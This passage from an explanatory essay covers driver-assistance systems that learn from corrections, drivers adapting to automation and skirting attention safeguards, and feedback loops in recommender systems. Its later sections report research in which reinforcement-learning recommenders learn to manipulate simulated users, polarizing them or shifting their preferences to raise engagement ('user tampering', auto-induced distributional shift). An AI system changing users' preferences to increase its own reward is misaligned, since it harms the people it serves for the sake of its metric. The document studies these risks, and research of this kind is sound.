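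If the original plan is 70 km/h, the driver demonstrates 80 km/h on every drive, and smoothing makes no difference, the successive plans are 75, 77.5 and 78.75 km/h. The remaining gap halves each time, so after *k* drives the plan is 80 − 10/2^*k*. Averaging slows the learning, but the plan still approaches the speed the driver demonstrates. If a driver overcorrected on every drive, the car would eventually learn the overcorrection.

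Most drivers would stop correcting before then, once the speed is close enough. Suppose this one wants 80 but tolerates anything between 76 and 84. The planned speed rises to 75, which still prompts a correction, then to 77.5, where it stays. If Porsche had started from 90 instead, the same driver would have brought it down to 85 and then 82.5. The system could therefore learn speeds 5 km/h apart for the same driver. Interventions mostly reveal the limits of a driver's tolerance, and the manufacturer's starting speed determines whether the system finds the lower or upper limit.

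### The simulator study

Schwager and colleagues internally recruited 43 regular users of driver assistance for a study in a simulator on a moving platform. The route was 4.5 km of winding country road and took about three and a half minutes. After two practice runs, each participant drove it three times with the ordinary system and then three times with the learning one, which had already processed corrections from the earlier drives. In each set, participants could intervene on the first two drives but not on the third.

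| | Ordinary system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time using the pedals | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time with a changed set speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

Forty of the 43 gave the learning system's speed profile the higher rating, and 34 were more satisfied with that system in general.

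Intervention time fell partly because of how the team counted it. With the ordinary system, they counted a driver who added 5 km/h on a straight as intervening for as long as the extra speed lasted. The learning system carried the same 5 km/h over to the next drive, where the team counted only new changes. The records could therefore show constant intervention on one drive and none on the next, even if the car went at the same speed. Not having to move the lever again is a real benefit to the driver, but moving it takes only a moment, and the measure includes the whole straight. Pedal use is a fairer comparison, and it fell by nearly half.

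Every participant drove the ordinary system first, because the learning system needed their corrections. They had driven the road five times before they tried the learning system, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The team had also told them that the driving functions adjusted to drivers' preferences in some way. Participants who believed this may have rated the ordinary system lower because its behaviour hadn't changed after two drives of corrections.

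The study also didn't test a version that was simply a little faster for everyone. Porsche's commuters mostly wanted more speed, so some of the simulator participants may have liked the learned profile because it made the car livelier, rather than because it was personal. Practice and expectation probably cannot explain a preference shared by 40 of the 43 participants. But the sessions lasted an hour, so they don't show whether participants would still have liked the learned profile after a month of commuting, or whether they would ever have stopped correcting it.

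### Learned mistakes and unexplained speeds

In the simulator, the system learned from every intervention, including accidental ones. Participants who had taught it something by mistake found the lesson difficult and irritating to undo. The averaging step helps to explain why. If a driver's foot slips and the car reaches 90 km/h where the plan was 70, the next plan is 80. The driver then has to brake to 70 on the following drive to bring the plan down to 75, and again on the drive after that to bring it to 72.5. Each touch of the brake also switches the function off.

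Accidental interventions would be a regular problem on real roads. The commuters in the 2024 study made 77 in 165 drives, or almost one every two drives. A system that learned from every intervention would also learn the wrong lesson from those that traffic made necessary. Someone who brakes for a cyclist at a junction does not want the car to slow down there every morning. Schwager and colleagues therefore propose software that first classifies the reason for each intervention and then learns only from those a driver makes consistently in the same place. This should filter out most slips, but the system would learn more slowly. An undo function is another remedy.

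Participants most often complained that the system gave no explanation for its speed. The display might show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier run. Participants wanted an icon or a short text to indicate this. Several preferred the learning system's speed profile but gave the ordinary system a higher general rating, mainly because they were uneasy at not knowing the reason for the car's speed.

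Kia and Genesis have an easier task here because three traits fit on one screen. Porsche's method produces a different speed for every stretch of road, which would be hard for a driver to review as a list. The car could still mark the places where it departs from the standard plan.

### Satisfaction or resignation

The road study gives carmakers some reason to measure success by the number of interventions. Drivers who intervened more often per minute tended to be less satisfied (a rank correlation of −0.60, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation), and all 17 agreed that they would be happier if they had to intervene less. But the link was clear only for interventions in situations the function was designed to handle, and drivers seemed to forgive having to intervene in other situations.

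However, the correlation compares different people during one week, so it does not show that a driver who intervenes less over a year has become happier. The car may suit them better, or they may have decided that correcting it isn't worth the effort. They may also have come to like how it drives, as could happen with headway. Drivers who switch the function off drop out of the record, as departing taxi riders do, so the company would also need to know how much of each trip people drive with it on. In the 2024 study, drivers were told to use it as much as possible, which hides this kind of resignation.

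In the simulator, resignation is an unlikely explanation for the fall, because the questionnaire results improved along with the counts. Drivers on the road don't fill in questionnaires, but a carmaker could run an experiment with those who agreed to it. The software would update the speed profile at a random half of the places where a driver regularly intervened and leave the others unchanged. After some weeks, the company would look at the unchanged places. It would also let the driver try both the car's original speed and the speed the driver had previously demonstrated there, without saying which was which.

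| What happened to the driver | Interventions at the unchanged places | Speed chosen in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Still wants the old correction | Continue | The driver's |
| Gave up correcting | Stop | The driver's |
| Came to like the car's speed | Stop | The car's |

If interventions stopped at the updated places but continued at the others, the updates probably stopped them. Separating the last two rows requires more than the intervention count, because the driver stays off the pedals in both.

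Explicit feedback could also help, because it lets people report when the car is driving well. Kalabić, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers' preferred driving styles*, had simulator passengers label the car's current driving as good or bad, and each label directly changed how hard the car could accelerate, brake and corner. The method settled on a preferred style for each person, but the study had only three participants, who had little to do during the ride except give labels.

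## How automated driving changes what people tolerate

A system can learn well from a driver's corrections only if the driver's preferences stay roughly the same. They may not, because several experiments have found that a period of automated driving can change how people drive afterwards, including how much room they leave to the car ahead. Traffic researchers call this behavioural adaptation, a change in road users' behaviour that follows a change to the vehicle or road and that its designers did not intend.

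### Closer following after automation

In a German simulator experiment on automated convoys, 19 people first drove manually for 12 km behind a car travelling at 100 km/h. Automation then drove for 33 km and kept a headway of only 0.3 seconds, about 8 metres at that speed. When the participants took over again for the final 12 km, the car in front pulled well ahead, so they had to close up and choose their own gap.

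The drivers' average headway fell from 2.7 seconds before the automated stretch to 2.1 seconds after it, a difference of about 17 metres. A few went as low as 0.5 seconds. After about 10 km, or six minutes, of driving, their headways were roughly back to where they had been just before the automation took over.

To check whether a long session alone could explain this, the team had 22 other people drive by hand throughout. Their headways grew over time instead of shrinking. The comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the team added this control group later, at a different university, and its members were about five years younger on average. Drivers in the automated group had also wandered more within their lane after the automation, but the control group developed the same habit, which suggests that automation wasn't the cause.

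More than 80% of the people in the automated group described the system's gap as very close. Over half found the system highly uncomfortable, and nobody called it comfortable. Even so, about two thirds thought it was more safe than unsafe.

*Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the length of the gap kept by the automation affects how people later follow by hand. The study analysed data from 28 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds, on urban roads with a 40 mph limit. Each person first followed another car by hand, then alternated between automated and manual driving for about five minutes at a time. The automation kept a headway of 0.5 seconds in one half of the session and 1.5 seconds in the other.

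The average headway was 3.78 seconds in the first manual drive and 2.7 seconds in the manual drives after automation. That fall of more than a second probably overstates the effect. The first drive was always the one without prior automation, and participants may still have been getting used to the simulator. It's also an unusually long headway by the standards of real roads, and no control group drove by hand throughout. In a newer simulator study with 63 drivers, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, found that the average gap shrank by 0.13 seconds with each successive drive, apparently through familiarity. At that rate, familiarity would explain about 0.3 seconds of the fall in Leeds. (The German control group drifted the other way, so this is only a rough guide.)

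Comparing the two automated headways gives clearer evidence, because every participant experienced both and the team varied which came first. Participants' headways were 1.25 seconds shorter than in the first drive after the short automated gap, and 0.9 seconds shorter after the long one. The difference of 0.35 seconds is about 6 metres at 40 mph. Familiarity with the simulator cannot easily explain this difference, but it only just reaches statistical significance, so its true size is uncertain.

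Participants did not have to watch the road to be affected. Those who searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen during the automated drives reduced their headways as much as those who were free to look around. They may still have glanced up, though, and everyone saw the car ahead for a few seconds while taking over control.

### What drivers noticed

After the drives with the short gap, 84% of participants disagreed that the automation had kept a safe distance. Yet they themselves followed more closely after those drives than after drives with the gap that most of them considered safe.

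Almost all the drivers (92%) said they had not kept the same distance as the automation. They were right, since their average headway after the short gap was still about 2.5 seconds, five times as long as the automation's. But they seem to have missed that their headway had moved closer to the automation's. Their answers about whether the automation had changed their driving were unrelated to their measured headways after the short gap (a correlation of −0.01). Louw and colleagues report that after the long gap, drivers' accounts tended to be the opposite of what they had done (−0.34).

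A car that copied these people's later driving would therefore learn a gap that automation had helped to shorten without their knowing it. Nobody in the study objected to a gap of 2.5 seconds, but if the car adopted each new gap and the process repeated, the gap could shrink to lengths that the same people call unsafe. Learning only from manual driving, as Kia's system does, would not fully prevent this, because automation also influences how people later drive manually.

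Both experiments measured the gap people choose when they drive, not the shortest gap they would tolerate when the car drives. The two probably change together.

### Why people might close up

One explanation is sensory adaptation. After twenty minutes driving 8 metres behind another car, a gap of 50 metres looks large. Such an effect should fade within minutes, as it did in the German experiment. Sensory adaptation explains the Leeds results less well, because the people there were busy looking for arrows.

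Another possibility is that people follow closely, nothing bad happens, and they conclude that close following is less dangerous than they had thought. The new belief would probably last longer, since a few more kilometres of uneventful driving would give them no reason to revise it. The quick recovery in the German experiment counts against this, at least as the whole explanation. So does the fact that the Leeds participants still called the short gap unsafe.

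A third account is the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they feel near a target level. If close following starts to feel less risky, drivers follow more closely until the risk they feel returns to its usual level. Louw and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, in which drivers grow comfortable with short gaps and apply a new limit of acceptable risk when they drive themselves. Some researchers dispute Wilde's theory because they doubt that people monitor risk all the time. They think people respond only when risk crosses a threshold.

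Some of the effect may also be inertia, since drivers who took over close behind another car may not have bothered to drop back. In Leeds, headways fell by 1.23 seconds when the lead car was still there as the driver took over, and by 0.92 seconds when it had turned off and a new car appeared later. Inertia can't explain all of the effect, because headways fell substantially even when drivers had to catch up with a new car, as they did in Germany too.

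Researchers could separate the first two explanations by asking people to judge distances and dangers before and after the automated drive. Sensory adaptation should change how people judge distance, while learning should change how they judge danger.

### Studies that found no change, or the opposite

Experience with ordinary adaptive cruise control has no consistent effect on headway. Louw and colleagues cite one study in which drivers followed more closely and drove faster, another in which experienced users kept longer headways and drove more slowly, and a third that found no change. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) cites field research in which drivers kept longer headways when using cruise control than when driving by hand.

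The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. While cruise control is on, the headway depends largely on the car's settings and is a poor guide to how the person will drive afterwards. The settings might also explain some of the remaining disagreement. If people drift towards whatever gap they experience, cruise control with a long headway would make some drivers more cautious, and a short headway would make some less cautious. This is a guess, but it would fit the contrast between the two automated gaps in Leeds.

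Automated vehicles could also influence people who drive near them. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014) had 30 people follow a car on a simulated motorway. Participants followed the car more closely, and spent more time less than 1 second behind it, when the vehicles in a neighbouring platoon kept headways of 0.3 seconds rather than 1.4 seconds. The effect did not carry over from one condition to the next.

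Chen and colleagues found no such imitation when they varied the share of automated trucks on a simulated motorway. When that share rose from a fifth of the vehicles to four fifths, the time drivers spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1% of their following time. As with the unhappy taxi riders who leave a service, the average changed without any sign that individuals had. People left more room behind trucks than behind cars, and with more trucks on the road, the time they spent behind one rose from 8% to 48% of their following time. The share of close following did not change significantly behind cars or behind trucks when each was analysed separately.

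The two studies may not conflict. The automated trucks kept relatively long gaps and travelled in groups of only two or three, so drivers had no tight platoon to imitate. Chen and colleagues also measured whole drives, which would dilute a brief reaction to a passing platoon.

People who drive directly behind an automated car seem to follow it more closely than they would a human driver. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarizes several studies that found this. The researchers in one field experiment thought people were exploiting the automated car's cautious driving. That would be a change in behaviour, but there are other explanations too. *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined driving data from Lyft's automated cars and found that differences in traffic conditions, in how steadily the lead vehicle drove and in its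 general driving characteristics all contributed to the shorter headways. A smooth, predictable car is easier to follow closely, and drivers can do so without changing in any lasting way.

### Attention over several weeks

The experiments on headway lasted an hour or two. Researchers have followed drivers for longer on real roads, but mostly to study attention. Partial automation steers and keeps a gap from the car ahead, while the driver is still responsible for watching the road. A driver who looks away accepts what the car does without checking it.

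For their field trial, Reagan and colleagues lent 29 people around Boston Volvos with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for four weeks. They divided the participants into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the research. The table shows the share of time on limited-access roads that drivers spent on distracting tasks that used their hands and eyes, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

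| | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first more attentive with Pilot Assist than without it, and by the end they were less attentive. This looks like growing complacency, but the data for the last two weeks cover only 1.0 hour of Pilot Assist use in total for group A and 0.6 for group B. Group C used Pilot Assist far more. Its members were distracted from the start, possibly in part because their training stressed the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. With cruise control alone, overall distraction changed little in any group.

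A second study from the same institutions shows people adapting to the safeguards themselves. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot who drove about 12,000 miles with it over a month. When the car detected no hands on the steering wheel, it reminded them to apply force to it, and it issued stronger warnings if they did not respond. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how quickly they had to nudge the wheel. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the alerts.

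A developer who used escalations as implicit feedback would conclude that these drivers had become much more attentive. The drivers had in effect learned from the car to produce the signal it monitored, so that signal no longer showed how attentive they were.

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) found less cause for alarm in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, which followed 30 commuters near Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks. On one random day a week, they told each participant not to use the automation. This made the comparison fairer than in most field studies, because drivers tend to switch automation on when the road is easy, which is also when they would be more inclined to text or daydream. Drivers did more secondary tasks with automation than when they chose to drive by hand. But neither secondary tasks overall nor signs of fatigue differed significantly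 between driving with automation and driving on the days when they had to drive by hand.

System warnings still became more frequent over the weeks, so these drivers did adapt in some way. Texting also rose after the first week, but it did so on days without automation too. Participants may have texted less at first because the camera was new. A study without such control days could mistake the increase for complacency about the automation.

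At higher levels of automation, drivers may do other things but must take over when the car prompts them. In a simulator study of repeated use, Wörle and Metz (2023) report that about half the participants slept during automated driving, which the researchers had not expected. People know that sleeping in a simulator is safe, so the share who sleep on a real motorway could be much lower.

### Changes for the better

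Getting used to something can also help a passenger. *Nutritional and Behavioral Countermeasures as Medication Approaches to Relieve Motion Sickness* describes repeated exposure to a motion as one of the most effective ways to become less prone to sickness. In one virtual-reality experiment it reviews, nausea had fallen significantly by the last of five consecutive days. Evidence from real cars is less consistent. In a test reported in *Changes in Electroencephalography Activity of Sensory Areas Linked to Car Sickness*, a car repeatedly wove from side to side, and passengers usually felt worst about halfway through and better by the last round trip. In similar studies, however, the sickness kept rising or levelled off.

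If an adaptive car drives more gently at every sign of nausea, it may deprive the passenger of the exposure that would have got them used to normal driving. Someone who takes a taxi once a month will be glad of the gentle ride, but a daily commuter might be better off with a few weeks of slight discomfort, provided they had agreed to it.

Fear can also fade for good reasons, as when a passenger stops tensing at a perfectly safe gap between cars. There is little direct evidence on this. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* draws on interviews with 103 Tesla drivers, some of whom reported less stress and less aggressive driving with standard Autopilot. But overreliance, looking away from the road and loss of driving skill also came up in the interviews, so a driver's greater ease doesn't prove that the old worry was unfounded. Nor does it settle whether a company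 may rely on a tolerance that its own cars have produced.

### When the car and the passenger both adapt

In all these studies, the automation behaved the same way however people reacted. An adaptive car would change in response to its passengers' reactions. The following model illustrates what could happen when the car and its passengers both adapt. The numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the model to real passengers.

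Let *g* be the headway that the car keeps and *p* the passenger's tolerated gap, both in seconds. After each ride, they change as follows:

change in *g* = *a*(*p* − *k* − *g*)

change in *p* = *b*(*g* − *p*)

In the first equation, the car's headway moves a fraction *a* of the way towards a target slightly below the shortest headway the passenger tolerates, by a margin *k*. This margin could arise because shorter gaps fit more cars on the road, or because software that treats a lack of complaints as approval gets no objection until the gap is already slightly too short. In the second equation, the passenger's tolerance moves a fraction *b* of the way towards the headway they have just experienced.

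Suppose *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.2 seconds, and both gaps start at 2.0 seconds. The car's first target is 1.8 seconds, so it shortens its headway by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 seconds, to 1.94. After the passenger rides at 1.94, the gap they tolerate shrinks by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006 seconds. That lowers the car's next target, and the process continues.

The difference between the two gaps, *d* = *p* − *g*, follows a simple rule:

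new *d* = (1 − *a* − *b*)*d* + *ak*

It settles at *ak*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.15 seconds here. From then on, the passenger's tolerated gap and the car's headway both fall by *b* × 0.15 = 0.015 seconds per ride. Each step is far too small to notice, but under these equations the decline continues indefinitely.

Now suppose that the passenger's tolerance also tends to return to its original level, *p*₀. This might happen through driving by hand, riding in other cars or just the passing of time. The second equation becomes:

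change in *p* = *b*(*g* − *p*) + *r*(*p*₀ − *p*)

Here *r* is the share of the lost tolerance that the passenger recovers per ride. The process settles when both changes are zero. The first equation then gives *g* = *p* − *k*, and substituting this into the second gives a total fall in the tolerated gap of *p*₀ − *p* = *bk*/*r*. With *r* = 0.05, the fall is 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 0.4 seconds, so the passenger ends up tolerating a gap of 1.6 seconds and the car keeps a gap of 1.4 seconds.

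| After | Tolerated gap, no recovery | Car's headway, no recovery | Tolerated gap, with recovery | Car's headway, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rides | 2.00 s | 2.00 s | 2.00 s | 2.00 s |
| 10 rides | 1.89 s | 1.74 s | 1.90 s | 1.75 s |
| 50 rides | 1.29 s | 1.14 s | 1.67 s | 1.48 s |
| 100 rides | 0.54 s | 0.39 s | 1.61 s | 1.41 s |

After ten rides, the passenger who recovers and the one who doesn't are almost impossible to tell apart. After a hundred, the first passenger's car keeps a fairly ordinary headway, while the second's follows nearly as closely as the vehicles in the German convoy. A short experiment could therefore measure the early changes perfectly and still not show how closely each car would eventually follow.

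The total fall, *bk*/*r*, does not depend on the car's learning speed, *a*, so slower updates delay the fall without making it smaller. It does depend on the margin *k*, which the company controls. If the car aimed for exactly what the passenger tolerates, the drift in this example would never start, and a fixed minimum headway would stop the car's part of it at any point. But if the company leaves some margin and sets no minimum, whether the fall ends early depends on the recovery rate, *r*. The total is 0.1 seconds at *r* = 0.2, but 2 seconds, the entire original gap, at *r* = 0.01.

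The little evidence on recovery is mixed. Drivers in the German experiment were back to normal after six minutes, and Gouy and colleagues saw no carry-over. If passengers recovered fully between rides, *r* would be 1 and the tolerated gap would fall by a negligible 0.02 seconds. Beggiato and colleagues' participants barely habituated to six close approaches over two months, which would also be consistent with full recovery, although they may instead have been slow to adapt.

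However, the German drivers had spent only about twenty minutes at the short gap, and they recovered while driving manually and choosing their own distance. Someone who rides in a driverless taxi every day and never drives gets no such practice. A tolerance built up over a hundred rides might also fade more slowly than one from a single session. Drivers' habits around Autopilot's reminders changed over a month of ordinary use, with nights and weekends in between, so at least some habits survive a break. But those habits concern attention, and tolerance for short gaps may not last in the same way.

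Louw and colleagues call for studies that last weeks or months. To measure recovery, such a study would have to track the gap regular passengers tolerate over many rides, then have a random half of them stop riding and test everyone again after a day, a week and a month.

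## Feedback loops in recommender systems

Experiments on passengers usually involve a few dozen people, but a company that runs a recommender system can test a change on hundreds of thousands of users at once. That makes recommenders good for studying how a system and its users affect each other.

Suppose a news app shows a reader more and more articles on one topic, and the reader keeps clicking them. The reader's tastes may have stayed the same while the app stopped offering anything else. Alternatively, repeated exposure may have changed the reader's tastes, although nobody designed the app to do that. A third possibility is that the app may have learned to change the reader's tastes because doing so leads to more clicks. The record of clicks can look the same in all three cases.

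### Learning only from what the system shows

A recommender learns how people respond to the items it shows them, but not how they would respond to other items. As a result, it can produce a narrow feed for someone with broad tastes.

Suppose a reader would click half of all articles about cooking and half of those about gardening. A simple recommender shows one of each, then always picks the topic with the higher click rate so far. If the reader clicks the cooking article and skips the gardening one, cooking's rate is 1 out of 1 and gardening's is 0 out of 1. After a hundred more cooking articles, cooking's rate will have fallen to about 50%, but it will still be above zero, so gardening never appears again. Half of such readers will click exactly one of the first two articles. Another 25% will skip both, and for them the first topic to get a click later shuts out the other in the same way.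 At least three quarters of readers with these balanced tastes would therefore end up seeing only one topic permanently.

A recommender that shows a reader only cooking articles might record about fifty clicks on cooking and none on gardening, even though the reader's interests haven't changed. Collecting more data this way doesn't help, because all of it is about cooking. The usual remedy is to show a few articles at random, which loses some clicks when a random article is a poor one.

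Clicks also hide people's reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who each click the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for them and would offer both an article on federal politics, which only Alice is likely to want. (Users who know that their clicks train the system may also click strategically, which distorts the record in a different way.)

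When developers train a new version on the old version's records, they carry these gaps forward. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which this kind of retraining made simulated users behave more alike. Pooled data could be one cause. If the first few hundred readers happen to click more on cooking, the system starts everyone else on cooking too.

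### Exposure that changes people

Recommendations can change people in ways nobody programmed, just as the drivers in Leeds followed other cars more closely after riding in an automated car that kept a short gap. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) mentions research in which people who had seen a fake news story once found it more believable afterwards. They would presumably be more interested in similar stories, and a system that counts clicks would then show them more.

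Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself caused, including changes in who uses the system. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. Such a shift can also be welcome, as when a collision warning changes its own data by helping drivers avoid crashes.

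Showing people a recommender system's prediction of how much they will like something can influence how much they say they like it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments on this effect, which is a form of anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it. In two of the experiments, people watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards. Their follow-up, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested different ways of displaying the prediction. Graphics biased people's ratings less than numerals did, but no design removed the bias.

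A viewer who sees a predicted rating of 4.5 stars may enjoy the programme more, or may enjoy it no more but feel that a 3 would be too far from the prediction. The follow-up found that part of the bias arises when the displayed prediction and the viewer's rating use compatible scales. That part probably comes from how people report their enjoyment, since the format of a number has little to do with how much they enjoy a programme.

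Ratings biased by the displayed predictions go back into the system. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but the system displays a prediction of 4 and the viewer's rating moves 30% of the way towards it, to 3.3. (The 30% is invented.) The company sees an error of 0.7 stars when the true error was 1. If the system then predicts 3.3 for a very similar programme, the viewer will give it 3.09, and if it predicts 3.09 for the next one, the viewer will give that about 3.03. The predictions get closer to the viewer's taste in this example, but at every step their errors look 30% smaller than they are.

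### When changing the user pays

The system described so far has no incentive to change the user. Long-horizon optimization creates one, because the system then chooses actions for their effect on total future reward, including effects that come from changing the user. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximize total reward over time.

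Suppose a recommender can show one of two items in each of two periods, and its reward is the chance of a click. Item A gives a reward of 0.6 whenever it appears. Item B gives only 0.4 now, but it changes the user so that the next period's reward rises to 0.9.

| Shown first | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Item B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A one-step learner, which considers only the current period, picks A because 0.6 is more than 0.4, while a planner that adds up both periods picks B because 1.3 is more than 1.2. Many planners discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for each period of delay. Such a planner picks B if 0.4 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which means γ must be above two thirds. If the change in the user lasts, a longer horizon favours B much more strongly. Over ten periods without discounting,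 B earns 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5, and A earns 6.

Item B could be the first episode of a demanding history series, which is slow at the start and absorbing once the viewer knows the background. It could also be a clip that leaves the viewer so worried about crime that they keep checking for more. The rewards are the same in both cases, and we can't tell from either total which future the user would endorse.

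A one-step learner isn't necessarily harmless either. If it shows B by chance, perhaps during random exploration, the user still changes. The learner then finds something that earns 0.9 and keeps showing it. It benefits from the change as a planner would, even though it didn't show B in order to change the user.

Planning ahead can also benefit the user. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) cites data from the music service Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. This is only a correlation, but if variety causes listeners to stay, a system that planned for years of subscriptions rather than this week's clicks would have a reason to broaden people's tastes.

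According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), recommenders have traditionally been one-step learners. By 2022, though, optimizing for long-term engagement was becoming more common, and work by YouTube, Meta and others had brought significant gains in real use.

### Planning by accident

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a recommender trained with reinforcement learning might learn to alter its users. Krueger and colleagues then asked whether a one-step learner could behave like a planner without its designers noticing. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score, and revealed if the training method would lead the software to learn that behaviour. An incentive can be present for years before a change in the training method reveals it.

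Their simplest test is a game that an agent plays against its own past self. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, so an agent that learns only from current rewards should defect. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating, like showing item B, gives up some reward now for more later.

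Ordinary one-step learners defected, as intended. The team then added population-based training, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and were copied more often. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each copy still trained only on its current reward. Q-learning, a common learning method, was set to ignore future rewards and still learned to cooperate without copying. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

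Something similar could happen in a company that has never used reinforcement learning. If engineers try several versions of a recommender for a month and keep whichever gets the most clicks, they are selecting for results over a month. A version that happens to make users easier to please will tend to be kept, even if no version plans ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in the topic of whichever article was in the top position, and they visited more or less often depending on how much they liked that article. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner. The simulation's rules guaranteed that readers' interests would drift, but this training method made them drift faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. The increase in drift appeared only in systems that predicted clicks with more than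 about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak systems may pass a safety check that stronger ones would fail.

Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused, worked well in the game but not on the simulated news site.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans coined the term "user tampering" for when a recommender changes a user's opinions or preferences as part of a strategy to increase later engagement. Their test compares the system's recommendations with those the same training would produce in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what people want. If the two sets of recommendations differ, the system is exploiting its influence on the user. This definition doesn't require the software to have intentions, and it doesn't count every change in a user as tampering.

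To test whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper with users' preferences, researchers simulated five users and had the algorithm recommend 30 articles to each, choosing from left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

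The system learned a strategy with three stages. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it used centrist and left-wing articles to infer whether the user was left-wing, right-wing or centrist. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more than before. The pattern was reversed for right-wing users. The centrist user mostly got centrist articles, because the system could not polarize that user.

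A rough calculation shows how the middle stage can increase total clicks. For the strong left user, each right-wing article gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one, so showing eight of them loses 2.4 clicks. If those eight raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to the maximum of 75%, fifteen later left-wing articles get 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 more clicks.

A much simpler system did about as well, however. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since the algorithm kept settling on tampering when a less manipulative strategy would have earned similar rewards. But it also means that a company in that position could give up tampering at little cost. (The simple system polarized users a little too, through the opposing articles it showed at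 random.)

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the planner had more to gain. Their users gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect the system to offer, and users with certain preferences behave more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. Averaged over 1,000 simulated users, the results were:

| | One-step learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
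| Value of the same items, by users' original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |

The planner's users were more engaged, but with items that would have had no value to them at the start. The one-step learner shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far. Penalizing such shifts reduced them but also lowered engagement.

Sparr (2022) simulated deliberate manipulation in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. Sparr rewarded some agents for pushing users' political beliefs apart and others for bringing them together. Sparr did not aim to show that anyone does this now or that current methods would allow it.

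All of these results come from simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance how those users would change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive. The simulations are therefore good evidence that some common training methods will learn to change users when doing so increases the algorithm's reward, but they are no evidence that real people change in the ways the researchers assumed. The rule in the tampering study has some support, since Christopher Bail and colleagues found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. But real users would also have to change quickly and predictably enough for an algorithm to learn the pattern from their clicks.

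### Changed choices and changed preferences

What people consume depends on what they like and on what they are offered. A restaurant that takes fish off the menu will sell none, even if customers like it as much as before. To find out whether a recommender has changed people's preferences, researchers have to offer everyone the same choices afterwards or ask people directly.

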